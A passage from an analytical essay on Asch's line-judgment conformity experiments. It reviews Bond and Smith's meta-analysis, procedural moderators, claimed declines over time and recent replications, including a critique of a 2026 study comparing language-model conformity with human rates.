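Differences between countries do not fully explain the variation either. The 97 American experiments had the same weighted mean of 0.92, and their *Q* of 228.97 on 96 degrees of freedom gives an I-squared of 58%. Bond and Smith tried to explain the American variation with eight recorded features, including majority size, participants' sex and date, but a significant amount remained unexplained. When they used only American experiments with Asch's 1956 lines, the unexplained variation was small enough to be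 due to chance. They suspect that researchers who departed from Asch's materials also changed other details that the eight features do not capture. Suspicion may also have contributed to the variation, since the deception is unlikely to have worked on every participant in so many experiments.

Franzen and Mader write that other researchers replicated Asch's result "remarkably consistently", and in the next sentence give the 25% average. This description is too generous, because a typical replication fell well short of Asch's figure and results varied widely across experiments. The recent results they report look more alike: 33% in their own experiment in Bern, 25% among 40 Japanese men, and 35% among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. With samples of this size, all three are compatible with a true rate of 29%, but three experiments are too few to show that the heterogeneity has gone away.

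### Converting d into percentage points

Many of Bond and Smith's findings are differences in *d*, which are hard to compare with an error rate. Dividing the mean error rate by the mean effect size gives a rough conversion. The unweighted mean effect size gives 29/1.06, or about 27 percentage points per unit of *d*, and the weighted mean gives 29/0.92, or about 32. Bond and Smith do not state whether the 29% is a weighted average, so it is best to keep both conversions. By either conversion, a difference of 0.1 in *d* corresponds to about three percentage points.

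The conversion factor is the standard deviation of individual error rates. In Asch's main experiment it was 3.84 errors in 12 trials, or 32 percentage points, which is consistent with the upper figure.

However, the standard deviation varies between experiments. The two imaginary groups of ten described earlier both had a yielding rate of 30%. If control participants make no errors, the group in which three people always yielded has a *g* of 0.62. In the other group, everyone yielded three times, so the standard deviation is zero and *g* is infinite. An experiment can therefore have a high *d* because its participants yielded often or because they all yielded about equally often.

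Even an exact *d* constrains the error rate only loosely. With 12 critical trials and error-free controls, a *d* of 0.92 is compatible with any error rate from about 4% to about 46%. The rate is about 4% if 46% of participants make exactly one error and the others make none, and about 46% if 46% of participants err on every trial and the others never do. Real experiments fall between these extremes, but we can't tell where from *d* alone.

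The conversion is also inaccurate for large effects. The largest *d* in the collection, 3.20, came from a sample of Indian Fijians. At 27 to 32 percentage points per unit of *d*, it converts to an error rate of 86% to 102%, but no experiment in the collection had an error rate above 60%. The conversion is accurate enough for small differences near the mean, such as the average difference between two large sets of experiments. For a single experiment, it is better to use the error rate in the original report.

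### Weaknesses of the method

Bond and Smith analysed the 133 results as if they were independent, although each report supplied two on average. Results from the same report share an experimenter, a room and often a control group, so they are likely to be similar. Bond and Smith acknowledge this and cite methodologists who consider the problem minor, which it is for the mean. Even if further results from the same report added no information, leaving the equivalent of 68 results, the margin of error around the mean of 0.92 would grow only from about 0.035 to 0.05, still much smaller than the differences between experiments.

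The missing standard deviations are more serious. Many researchers followed Asch in summarizing their results as a percentage of errors, and they often left out the standard deviation. For 33 of 75 studies (44%), Bond and Smith had to estimate the standard deviation from the number of critical trials. These are counts of studies, not of the 133 experiments. In the 41 studies that allowed a check, the standard deviation and the number of critical trials had a correlation of 0.86.

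A strong correlation is expected, since people who face more trials can make more errors. But experiments with the same number of trials can still differ greatly in spread. If participants in a 12-trial experiment averaged 0.6 errors with a standard deviation of 1, the true *g* would be about 0.6. With an estimated standard deviation of 3.8, close to Asch's, *g* would drop to 0.16. Such estimates make weak effects look weaker, so some of the heterogeneity may come from the method rather than the participants.

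Borrowed control groups probably did less harm. Of the 75 studies, 37 had no control group, so Bond and Smith used the results of Asch's control students. All 37 used one of his two sets of lines. The meta-analysis lists control means for these sets that appear to be proportions, which would put the error rate under 1% on the 1956 lines and at about 7% on the earlier set. The lines may have been harder or easier to judge in other laboratories because of the lighting or the viewing angle. If people there would have erred on 5% of trials with the 1956 lines when alone, the borrowed figure would inflate *d* by about 0.15. If they would have made no errors on the earlier lines, the borrowed 7% would lower *d* by about 0.2. Most of the experiments outside the United States tested their own control group, and nearly all of those found almost perfect accuracy. The exception was a study in Zaire,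 where control participants erred 15% of the time.

The published average may also be too high, because researchers who find no effect may never write it up. Bond and Smith report no test for this bias, but they reduced it by searching for dissertations, and at least ten of their reports are dissertations. Conformity research may also have less of this bias than other fields, because a failure to reproduce such a famous result is worth publishing, and the meta-analysis does include experiments with no effect. Still, adding 20 missing experiments of average size with an effect of zero would lower the weighted mean effect from 0.92 to about 0.75, which is equivalent to lowering the pooled rate by about five percentage points.

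### Later reanalyses

The only later meta-analysis of the line task seems to be Bond's *Group Size and Conformity* (2005), which reanalysed largely the same experiments to study the effect of majority size. It added four in which participants faced a single other person, and included 125 experiments from 62 reports in all. The weighted mean was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.93, and the plain mean was 1.03. *Q* was 427.25 on 124 degrees of freedom, which again gives an I-squared of 71%.

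This agreement is not independent confirmation because most of the data are the same. Bond searched for new experiments published between 1993 and 2003 but found none that met the criteria. Franzen and Mader still rely on the 1996 paper for their pooled result, as do Adetula and colleagues. The pooled human rate therefore still describes experiments from before the mid-1990s and does not yet include recent replications such as the one in Bern.

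## How the procedure changes the rate

Repetitions of Asch's experiment got different results partly because the experimenters made different choices, such as how many confederates to use, which lines to draw, and whether to seat people in one room or in booths. Bond and Smith ran a multiple regression on the eight features they recorded for the American experiments. It gives the difference in *d* associated with each feature when the other seven stay the same. A difference of 0.1 in *d* is about three percentage points.

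The eight features together account for about 18% of the variation in effect size, or 44% among experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines or a close variant. The coefficients are only correlations, since an experimenter who chose booths may have changed other things too. Experiments that varied one feature and held the rest constant are better evidence, but most were small.

### How many people disagree

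In Asch's 1955 article, participants facing one opponent answered correctly on nearly all trials. They erred on 13.6% of critical trials with two opponents and on 31.8% with three. Larger majorities added little to the error rate. Asch reasoned that three people already look like a fair sample of what anyone would see, so a fourth or fifth only confirms it.

The jump between majorities of two and three is large, but the flat part of the series is poorly measured. Bond lists 144 students for the whole series. If that total includes the 50 from the main 1951 experiment and the 37 controls, only 57 remain for the other five majority sizes, or about 11 each. If their scores varied as much as those in the monograph, each average has a margin of error of about 20 points, so Asch could easily have missed a ten-point rise. The size of the largest majority is also uncertain, because Asch gave it as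 16 in 1951 and changed it to 10–15 in a reprint. Several later analysts overlooked the correction.

Two of those analyses produced the best-known formulas for majority size. In *The social impact of majorities and minorities* (1981), Bibb Latané and Sharon Wolf proposed that influence grows as a power of the number of opponents, *N*:

influence = *s* × *N*^0.46

Here *s* is a constant that sets the scale. Each doubling of the majority raises influence by 38%, and there is no upper limit. Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod's *Social influence model* (1984) instead uses an S-shaped curve, which also needs a scaling constant:

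influence = *s* × exp(−4 × exp(−*N*^1.75))

This curve rises steeply up to three opponents and then stops. Scaling both formulas to match Asch's 31.8% for three opponents shows how far apart they are:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latané and Wolf | 19% | 26% | 32% | 36% | 50% |
| Tanford and Penrod | 7% | 28% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Neither the power curve nor the S-shaped curve matches Asch's whole series. The power curve predicts rates that are much too high for one opponent and for eight. The S-shaped curve reproduces the plateau but predicts double the observed rate for two opponents. Tanford and Penrod found in a meta-analysis that their S-shaped curve fitted better than the power curve, but they included experiments in which the majority was not unanimous, and a single correct ally drastically reduces yielding.

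Bond and Smith could not determine which formula was best either. The S-shaped curve, the power curve and a straight line fitted the American experiments almost equally well, with the S-shaped curve marginally the worst. They kept the S-shaped curve on theoretical grounds and report a coefficient of 3.16. With that coefficient, going from two opponents to three adds about 0.4 to *d*, or 11 to 13 percentage points, while going from three to any larger number adds about 0.01. The coefficient therefore mostly compares majorities of two with all the others, and only five of the 133 experiments worldwide had a majority of two.

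In a later review, Bond found 16 studies that had varied the size of a unanimous majority, five of them using line judgments. Their results conflict, which may explain why the search for one formula failed. Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley (1968) tested 154 students in booths with majorities of two to seven and found that conformity rose steadily as the majority grew. Rosenberg (1961) tested 227 men, also in booths, and found that conformity fell when the majority went from three to four.

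Bond argues that how conformity changes with the number of opponents depends on why people yield. If they treat the others' answers as evidence, the first opponent should matter most, because later ones largely repeat the same information. If they fear standing out, the second and third should matter more than the first, because disagreeing with one person is common and carries no stigma. The use of others' answers as evidence should have a stronger effect when people answer privately, and the fear of standing out when they answer aloud and face to face.

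Latané and Wolf demonstrated their curve on two sets of data, and both fit this account. One came from the booth experiment by Gerard and his colleagues, where answers were private, and the other from a study of 1,008 students who gave private opinions after learning the views of people who were not present. Asch's plateau comes from people answering aloud. In an experiment by Insko and colleagues (1985), 203 women judged colours, and raising the majority from one to four affected public answers more than private ones. Bond's meta-analysis also found that the effect of majority size differed between public and private answers, and between face-to-face groups and booths. A rate from a majority of three is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one from a majority of eight when people answer aloud, but a riskier one when they answer in private.

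### How wrong the majority is

People should rely more on others when they are less sure of what they see, so they should conform more often when the majority chooses a line close to the correct one than when it makes an obvious mistake. Bond and Smith's analysis of American studies is consistent with this. Each additional inch of error lowers *d* by 0.17, or conformity by about five percentage points. In the full international collection, the estimate was about half as large and not statistically significant.

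Inches may be the wrong unit for measuring the majority's error, however. In Asch's monograph, the majority was wrong by 1¼ inches both when it matched an 8-inch standard with a 6¾-inch line and when it matched a 3-inch standard with a 4¼-inch line. Participants erred on 53% of the first kind of trial, where the majority's error was 16% of the standard's length, and on 30% of the second, where it was 42%. Bond and Smith found that relative error predicted differences between experiments less well than error in inches did, but averaging the error over an experiment obscures differences between trials like this one.

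Deutsch and Gerard made the judgment harder in another way, by having participants answer from memory. Their 1955 experiment used Asch's 18 trials and a majority of three. Each participant went through the series twice, once with the lines in view and once with the lines removed about three seconds before anyone answered. Face-to-face participants repeated the majority's error on 25% of critical trials with the lines in view and on 34% from memory.

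The order of the two series also mattered. Across all the conditions in which people did both, those who began with the memory series made 5.7 such errors in total, compared with 4.1 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that giving in once, when the task was hard, made it easier to give in again.

Bond and Smith also tested whether people yield more when the majority is wrong on a larger share of trials. The coefficient was positive but not significant. It is also too small to matter here, since it implies a difference of less than one percentage point between Asch's two series, where the majority was wrong on 58% and 67% of trials.

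### Women and men

Among the American experiments, the weighted mean effect was 0.85 in the 59 that tested only men and 1.04 in the 26 that tested only women, a gap of five or six percentage points. Differences between laboratories do not seem to explain the gap, because it was slightly larger in the 17 experiments that tested both sexes (0.89 for men and 1.11 for women). In the regression, the share of women had the largest standardized effect of the eight features. Its coefficient of 0.002 per percentage point also gives a difference of about 0.2 between an all-male and an all-female sample.

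It is not clear why women conform more than men. Bond and Smith thought that women might be more sensitive to the presence of others, which would make the gap wider in face-to-face groups and when the majority hears the answer. They found neither pattern, nor any sign that the gap had narrowed over the years. An all-male rate such as Asch's would probably be about three points higher in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

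### Who the majority are

People may also conform more to members of their own group. Bond and Smith found that an out-group majority, one the experimenter had identified as belonging to a different group from the participant, lowered *d* by 0.21 (about six percentage points) in the American experiments. Only 12 of the 133 experiments worldwide used an out-group majority, and the effect was not significant across the full set.

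*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) reports a far larger difference, from a British experiment. A teaching page, *Abrams et al (1990)*, describes the procedure. Psychology students judged lines with three confederates, whom the experimenter introduced as either psychology or ancient history students from a prestigious university. The confederates were wrong on nine of the 18 trials. Half the participants answered aloud. The others sat nearest, as if by chance, when the experimenter asked for someone to note down the answers, so they wrote their own on the sheet in private.

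| Majority | Answering aloud | Answering privately |
|---|---|---|
| In-group (psychology) | 58% | 33% |
| Out-group (ancient history) | 8% | 26% |

The experiment had no neutral condition, although writers often quote a "neutral" rate of 32% beside the 58% and the 8%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), for example, describes an "identity-neutral baseline" of 32% that rose to 58% with an in-group and fell to 8% with an out-group. The 32% is actually the experiment's overall rate, 138 conforming answers out of 432, pooled over all four cells of the table. It matches Asch's 1951 error rate by coincidence.

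The mistake affects Soffer and colleagues' comparison of models with people. They report that an in-group majority raised the average conformity of 12 language models from 13.3% to 16.7%, and call this increase much smaller than the human rise from 32% to 58%. Without a neutral human rate, models and people can be compared only on the gap between in-group and out-group majorities. That gap was 50 points for people answering aloud, 7 points for people answering privately (not statistically significant), and 9 points for the models. Whether the models respond less to group identity than people do therefore depends on which human condition they are compared with.

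The experiment was small, with about 12 participants per cell. Its 432 answers, at nine per person, come to 48 participants, although the teaching page counts 50. A gap of 50 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but the exact percentages are rough. Abrams and colleagues conclude that being overheard creates pressure to agree only when the listeners belong to one's own group. Participants were also less certain of the answer when the confederates were from their own group, so fear of disapproval is probably not the whole explanation.

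### Aloud, in a booth, or in private

Deutsch and Gerard compared face-to-face groups with their partitioned setup, which should weaken normative influence:

| Condition | Lines in view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 25% | 34% |
| Behind partitions | 23% | 26% |
| Behind partitions, with a group prize | 47% | 57% |

The partitions lowered the rate by only two points when the lines were in view. Many participants had not realized that the others couldn't identify their answers, so the partitions may have hidden the others' faces without making participants feel anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard report the overall reduction as significant at the 0.001 level. That significance level is hard to reconcile with groups of 13, because differences of this size would often arise by chance if scores varied as widely as Asch's did.

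The prize had a much clearer effect, doubling the rate. Deutsch and Gerard told these participants that they were one of 20 groups and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. An error by any member counted against the whole group, which should have encouraged correct answers. Seven of the 15 participants said, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the others, whereas none of those behind partitions without a prize said so. Belonging to a team with a common goal therefore seems to create more normative pressure than sitting in the same room.

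The largest reductions came from having participants record their own judgment before learning the others'. When they wrote it on a sheet of paper that they later threw away, the face-to-face rate fell from 25% to 8%, and the rate behind partitions from 23% to 5%. Some participants behind partitions wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy tablet that is erased by lifting its plastic cover. They erased each judgment before the next trial, so nobody else could see it, and yielded on 14% of trials, compared with 23% when they wrote nothing down. Even a private record made people less willing to change their answer. An experiment that asks for a first answer and then reveals the majority's is therefore not comparable with Asch's.

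Other comparisons of public and private answers gave conflicting results. In Asch's small variation, having participants write their answers cut the error rate by two thirds. In the experiment by Abrams and colleagues, participants who answered privately yielded less to an in-group and more to an out-group. Across the American experiments, Bond and Smith found practically no difference (−0.01). Opposite effects may have cancelled out, but only 14 of the 133 experiments worldwide hid the participant's answer from the majority, so the comparison included few experiments with private answers.

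Bond and Smith's meta-analysis compared experiments that used live confederates with experiments that put people in booths. They expected less yielding in booths, and they found it among American experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines or a close variant. Among experiments with other lines, people yielded significantly more in booths. Averaged over both kinds, the coefficient for booths was +0.09 and not significant.

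Bond and Smith had not predicted this interaction and warn against giving it much weight. Of the 50 experiments with the 1956 lines, 44 used live confederates, so the expected result depends on six booth experiments. Of the 47 with other lines, 28 used booths. Researchers who drew their own lines probably changed other parts of the procedure too. In a further analysis of experiments from all countries that used the 1956 lines, Bond and Smith removed four outliers. Booths and private answers were then both associated with less yielding, as the theory predicts. This is weak support, because removing results that fit a model badly makes the model look better.

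### Participants who see through it

All these experiments depend on deception, and some participants probably recognize it. Asch (1952), a reprint of his 1951 chapter, states that suspicion was rare because the situation affected participants so quickly. Bond and Smith were less sure that the deception worked.

Participants who suspect the deception could lower the measured conformity rate. If unsuspecting participants yield on 37% of trials and suspicious ones never do, the rate falls to 30% when one participant in five is suspicious. It falls to 25%, the average for the closest copies of Asch's procedure, when about one in three is. Suspicion could also raise the rate, because someone who guesses what the experimenter is studying may play along.

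Excluding suspicious participants only partly solves the problem, because it may remove more resisters than yielders and so raise the rate. A participant who resisted can easily say afterwards that he saw through the trick, while one who yielded has less reason to admit suspicion. Asch discarded the results of suspicious participants, so a replication that keeps everyone could report a lower rate than his even if its participants behaved the same way.

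*Asch's "conformity study" without the confederates* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a version of the experiment that Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai ran in Japan without confederates. They tested 104 people in groups of four, all wearing filter glasses like those for 3-D films. In each group, three people wore identical glasses and the fourth wore a different pair, which made a different comparison line appear to match. The majority therefore believed the answers they gave and did not have to act.

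The women in the minority followed the majority on an average of 3.44 of the 12 critical trials, or 29%, while the men were not swayed. Adetula and colleagues give the sample as 40 men and 64 women. If each group contained only one sex, 10 men and 16 women faced a majority, too few for a precise estimate of either rate. The difference between the sexes is in the same direction as the American one but far larger.

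The results suggest that yielding does not depend on actors, at least among women. They cannot show how much suspicion affected earlier rates, because the procedure also differed in other ways. The person in the minority always answered third, after only two opponents. Everyone in a group also knew one another. Many of Asch's participants knew the confederates too, although Mori and Arai present this as a departure from Asch. Bond and Smith found little difference between friends and strangers in the American experiments.

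### Features that must match

Each feature below is worth checking before comparing two rates. Percentages are error or yielding rates from single experiments, and the last column gives Bond and Smith's American coefficients in units of *d*.

| Feature | Best direct comparison | American coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents heard before answering | 14% with two, 32% with three (Asch) | +0.4 from two to three, almost nothing beyond |
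| Unanimity | 32% if unanimous, 5.5% with one correct ally (Asch) | Not tested |
| Size of the majority's error | 53% on an 8-inch line, 30% on a 3-inch line, both wrong by 1¼ inches (Asch) | −0.17 per inch |
| Lines in view or remembered | 25% in view, 34% from memory (Deutsch and Gerard) | Not tested |
| Sex of participants | *d* of 0.89 for men, 1.11 for women (17 experiments) | +0.2 for all women against all men |
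| Majority's group | Aloud: 58% in-group, 8% out-group (Abrams and colleagues) | −0.21 for an out-group |
| Room or booths | 25% face to face, 23% behind partitions (Deutsch and Gerard) | +0.09 for booths, not significant |
| Answer public or private | 37% aloud, 12.5% in writing (Asch) | −0.01 for private, not significant |
| Own answer recorded first | 25% without, 8% with (Deutsch and Gerard) | Not tested |
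| Shared goal | 23% without, 47% with (Deutsch and Gerard) | Not tested |
| Suspicious participants | Size and direction unknown | Not tested |

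## How the rate has changed since the 1950s

Bond and Smith's regression also included the date of the experiment. Asch's participants were students in the early 1950s, and several psychologists have argued that later students conformed less. If so, 37% describes one generation, and the current human rate is lower. Bond and Smith found a decline in the American experiments, but their estimate is imprecise, and a large recent experiment in Switzerland produced a rate close to Asch's.

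### Replications from 1974 to 1990

The case for a decline began with the psychologist Knud Larsen, who repeated the experiment three times and, as Bond and Smith recount, linked each result to the politics of the day. In 1974 he reported that American men conformed less than Asch's participants had. He thought McCarthyism, the hunt for communist sympathizers in American public life in the early 1950s, had made Asch's students unusually conformist, while his own students, in the Vietnam War era, were readier to question authority. In 1979 Larsen and three colleagues found a higher rate, similar to Asch's according to a teaching handout, Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019). Larsen pointed to the decline of student activism and a stronger interest in careers. In his third experiment, in 1988, the rate was somewhat lower, and he suggested that a revival of protest might be the reason.

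Larsen added these explanations after seeing the results. Bond and Smith object that most such explanations are speculation, because nobody directly measured the attitudes that had supposedly changed. The 1979 experiment also used a different majority size and a different mix of men and women, either of which could have changed the rate. Chance alone could also produce such swings. If individual scores vary as much as Asch's did, two experiments with 35 participants each (the average in Bond and Smith's collection) can differ by up to about 15 percentage points even when the underlying rate is the same.

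In 1980, Perrin and Spencer reported a conformity rate in Britain that was too far below Asch's for chance to explain. They tested students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, and according to a University of Derby web page, only one answer in 396 followed the wrong majority. With Asch's 12 critical trials per person, 396 answers would come from 33 students. The rate of 0.3% is below the 0.7% at which Asch's control students erred with no majority present, so the group had no visible effect. Perrin and Spencer called Asch's result a "child of its time" and argued that universities had come to encourage individuality and questioning, but they too offered this explanation after the fact. Their choice of students is a rival explanation, since people who measure and calculate every day may trust their own eyes more than others do.

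Their 1981 paper casts doubt on a purely historical explanation. It included young offenders on probation, who faced probation officers as confederates and, according to Psychology Rocks, yielded about as often as Asch's students. It also included unemployed West Indian participants, who Bond and Smith report yielded much more than the white students. All these people lived in the same country at about the same time, so the decade cannot explain the differences between them, but the consequences they faced for disagreeing might. Probation officers have power over probationers that students do not have over one another. The probationers also differed from the students in background, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it is closer to one than Larsen's sequence is.

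Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin repeated the experiment in 1985 with British and American students. The British students conformed at a low rate, but more than Perrin and Spencer's students had. Nicholson and his colleagues suggested that this was because the Falklands War of 1982 had made Britain more cohesive, but they did not measure cohesion. Their American students, whose country had not fought in that war, conformed slightly more than the British students, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lalancette and Standing's *Asch fails again* (1990) reported no conformity among Canadian students in a variant of the procedure.

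Before collecting data, Lamb and Alsikafi (1980), in *Conformity in the Asch experiment*, predicted higher conformity rates than in earlier studies. They based this on the sociologist David Riesman's claim that modern societies produce more and more "other-directed" people, who take their cues from those around them. They also predicted that participants who were more other-directed would yield more, and both predictions held. Because they measured other-directedness, their explanation of who yields has better support than Larsen's. The evidence that society as a whole had changed is weaker, since one experiment with a high rate does not establish a trend.

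Lamb and Alsikafi also suggested a possible non-political explanation. Asch's experiment had become famous, and students who recognized it might behave differently. The researchers expected these students to conform more, but did not find this, and proposed a "defiant subject effect", in which people who recognize the experiment resist on purpose. They thought this might partly explain Larsen's low rate in 1974. If they were right, the measured rate could fall as more students learned about Asch, even if conformity outside the laboratory stayed the same.

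Some experiments in this period still found reasonably high levels of conformity. Bond and Smith list experiments from Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands between 1981 and 1990 with levels comparable to Asch's, including the British experiment by Abrams and colleagues. The Belgian researchers Doms and van Avermaet called the effect "a timeless phenomenon" in the title of their 1981 paper.

### The American trend

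Comparing a single replication with Asch's original is weak evidence of change over time, because the two studies differ in much besides their dates. Bond and Smith's regression is better evidence because it holds the other seven features constant. With those controls, *d* fell by 0.008 per year (significant at the 1% level). Over 40 years, that is a drop of 0.32, or about 9 to 10 percentage points in the conformity rate.

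Without the other features in the regression, the coefficient is only −0.004 per year, or four to five points over 40 years, and is not significant. A result that appears only after adjustment deserves suspicion, but the correlations that Bond and Smith publish explain this one. Later American experiments tended to include more women and to use majorities whose errors were smaller. Both features are associated with more conformity, so they would have hidden part of a decline. The correlations imply that these two features could account for the whole difference between the adjusted and unadjusted coefficients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, provided that the regression measured the effects of sex and error size correctly.

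The significance level is less secure. The test assumes that all the variation the eight features don't explain is sampling error, but that variation is about twice what sampling error would produce. Allowing for the excess widens the margin of error by nearly half and leaves the date effect on the border of significance at the 5% level. The data would then be compatible with a 40-year decline of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

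Larsen had proposed that conformity fell in the late 1960s and early 1970s and rose again later in the 1970s. Bond and Smith added a curved term to the regression, but it did not improve the fit, and they concluded that a straight line described the decline best. This counts against a large, lasting reversal, but the test could easily miss a dip of a few years. Bond and Smith did not test for a drop soon after the mid-1950s followed by a level stretch, which is the pattern McCarthyism would most naturally produce.

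They also found the decline when they added the experiments from other countries and controlled for cultural values. Once they had removed four outliers, the decline was stronger among the experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines. They consider rising individualism as one possible cause, but they had no yearly measure of it to compare with the conformity rates.

Two features of the data limit what the American coefficient can show about recent decades. Half of the 133 experiments worldwide had appeared by 1968, so most of the evidence is about the early part of the period. The American estimate also excludes the best-known failures to replicate Asch, by Perrin and Spencer and by Lalancette and Standing, because they took place outside the United States.

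The trend also explains little of the gap between Asch's 37% and the pooled 29%. At 0.008 per year, *d* would fall by about 0.1 between the publication of his monograph in 1956 and the median year of 1968. That is equivalent to about three of the eight percentage points, so the other five must have another source.

### Experiments since 1995

Researchers who doubt the decline cite replications that still find the effect. In *Conformity and independence revisited*, Neto (1995) tested women studying psychology at a Portuguese university, using a computer program that followed the original procedure as closely as possible. He reports that 59% of those who faced a majority conformed at least once, and that 28% yielded three to twelve times. The women who faced a majority also described considerable distress.

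Bond and Smith count this result as similar to Asch's, but the effect appears weaker. Asch's corresponding shares were 76% and 62%, the second more than twice Neto's. In the control groups, 27% of Neto's students made at least one mistake, compared with 5% of Asch's.

Neto's abstract reports the share of people who yielded rather than the share of answers on which they yielded, but it gives enough detail to calculate a range for the second. If 31% yielded once or twice and 28% yielded three to twelve times, participants yielded on between 10% and 33% of 12 critical trials. If each group yielded as often on average as its counterpart in Asch's experiment, the rate was about 20%. Neto showed that conformity had not disappeared, but his result fits a decline at least as well as it fits stability. The use of a computer may also explain the low rate, because it removed the pressure of a room full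 of people.

More recent experiments with live confederates found higher rates. Ušto and colleagues (2019) tested 95 male and female students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, each against five confederates. The students followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials. An online atlas of replications lists this experiment and the Swiss one by Franzen and Mader as the only two replications of Asch's 1956 monograph and records both as successful.

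Franzen and Mader ran their experiment at the University of Bern in March and April 2021 with 210 students, 61% of them women. They told PsyPost (*Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, 2023) that they had thought Asch's findings were overstated. In their paper, however, the first hypothesis is that the conformity rate would be substantial.

Each participant sat fifth in a row of six and heard four of the five confederates before answering. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the ten line judgments. Half the participants, chosen at random, received only a fixed 20 Swiss francs for taking part. The others received an extra franc for each correct judgment. After excluding eight people, three of whom had recognized the experiment or suspected the confederates, Franzen and Mader had 99 participants without the extra payment and 103 with it.

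Without the extra payment, participants answered wrongly on 33% of critical trials. The rate varied from 10% on one trial to 47% on another, so the choice of lines mattered as much as it had for Asch. The margin of error on the 33% is about five percentage points, calculated from the reported significance test.

Franzen and Mader call this a perfect replication of Asch's 36.8% because the two rates do not differ significantly. Their test seems to compare six trial averages with twelve, so it could detect only a large change. Comparing participants instead gives a difference of about four points, with a margin of error of nearly eight. The result is therefore compatible with no decline since the 1950s or with a decline of 11 points.

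Franzen and Mader had no control group, so it is also uncertain how these students would have answered alone. Hardly anyone erred when the confederates answered correctly, but a correct majority helps people to be right. Six of the ten judgments were fairly hard because the lines differed little in length, so some of the errors on critical trials may have been ordinary mistakes.

Participants who recognized the experiment seem to have had little influence on this result. Franzen and Mader excluded three participants, and another 24 guessed that the study was about group pressure or conformity. Excluding those 24 as well made no substantial difference. This is some evidence against a strong defiant subject effect, at least among students in Bern.

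### Paying for correct answers

Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so his 37% rate may not apply to decisions with consequences. In Bern, paying participants for correct answers lowered the error rate from 33% to 25%, or from 1.97 to 1.47 errors in six trials, a statistically significant difference. But someone who yielded on all six trials lost only six francs out of a possible 30, so the experiment doesn't show what a large reward would do.

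Earlier studies had found effects in both directions. Franzen and Mader summarize three that are especially relevant:

- Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness tasks in the presence of two confederates who were both wrong. The prospect of $20 for the most accurate cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, and raised it when the task was hard.
- Bhanot and Williamson had 391 people answer trivia questions online while showing them the most popular answer. Paying for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often.
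- Fujita and Mori found that conformity disappeared when people earned individual rewards, but they had only ten participants in that condition, and some of their participants may have noticed the trick with the filter glasses.

Franzen and Mader's result can be reconciled with the studies in which payment increased conformity by looking at differences in task difficulty and rewards, though they think it casts doubt on those studies. Payment gives people a reason to be accurate. On an easy task they can see the right answer and say it, but on a hard one the majority may know better, so they have a reason to follow it. Baron and colleagues found both effects in a single experiment, and judging lines is closer to their easy task than to a trivia quiz. Deutsch and Gerard's offer of theatre tickets doubled yielding, but it is a different case because whole groups won or lost the tickets together.

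The effect of payment is also evidence about why people yielded. Participants who believed the group was right had no financial reason to contradict it. Those who stopped yielding for one franc must have thought their own answer was more likely to be correct, so at least eight of the 33 points probably came from answers that people doubted when they gave them. The share could be larger, because the reward was small and may have pushed unsure participants toward the group.

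### Political opinions and personality

After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates answered first, as before, and in a random half of the sessions they gave the opposite answers to those in the other half. The table gives the share of participants who said yes.

| Question | Group said yes | Group said no |
|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
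| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The gap between the columns averages 38 points, which Franzen and Mader report as a conformity rate of 38%. If nobody deliberately opposed the group, the gap is the share of people whose answer depended on what the group said. This differs from the line task's yielding rate, because an opinion has no correct answer and some participants would have agreed with the group anyway. The equivalent gap for lines is close to 33 points, since almost nobody erred when the group was right. So the group seems to have influenced political answers about as much as judgments of length. But the political questions were mild, and many students may never have thought about them.

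Franzen and Mader also tested which traits predict yielding. Intelligence and self-esteem had no clear effect. Of the five broad personality traits they measured, only openness mattered, with more open people yielding less. Women yielded somewhat more than men, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The need for social approval, which resembles the other-directedness that Lamb and Alsikafi measured, had no effect overall and a small one among women. The experiment therefore gives little support to historical explanations based on a change in personality, although its questionnaire had only two questions per broad trait and may have missed real differences.

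### Extending the trend to the present

If conformity had kept falling at the rate Bond and Smith estimated, it should have been far below 33% by 2021, though how far depends on the starting point. When a report didn't date an experiment, they assumed it took place two years before publication, which puts the experiments in Asch's monograph at about 1954 and the median experiment at about 1966.

| Starting point | Years to 2021 | Fall in *d* | Expected rate in 2021 |
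|---|---|---|---|
| Asch's 37% | 67 | 0.54 | 20–22% |
| Pooled 29% | 55 | 0.44 | 15–17% |

Asch tested only men, so the first row must be adjusted before it can be compared with Bern. A sample with 61% women should have a conformity rate three or four points higher, which raises the expected rate to roughly 25%. The observed 33% is still higher. Comparing effect sizes avoids the rough conversion to percentages and gives a similar result. The Bern results correspond to a *d* of about 1.2 if control errors were zero. Asch's *d* was 1.12, and subtracting 67 years of decline would leave about 0.6.

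This is a reason to doubt that the decline continued at the same pace, but it does not refute Bond and Smith. They found the trend in experiments on Americans, while Franzen and Mader tested students in Switzerland, where nobody had measured the rate in the 1950s. If Swiss students yielded on 45% of trials then, which is possible, 33% would be a steep fall. Individual experiments also vary so much that one result of 33% would not be surprising even if the average had dropped to 20%. Finally, the calculation extends a straight line almost 30 years beyond the last experiments in the meta-analysis, and a real decline may have stopped during that time.

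The recent results are stronger evidence against the idea that high conformity was specific to McCarthy-era America. Students in Bern and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who had no experience of that period, yielded on about a third of critical trials. McCarthyism may have raised Asch's figure by a few points, but a rate of that size can occur without it.

### The rate today

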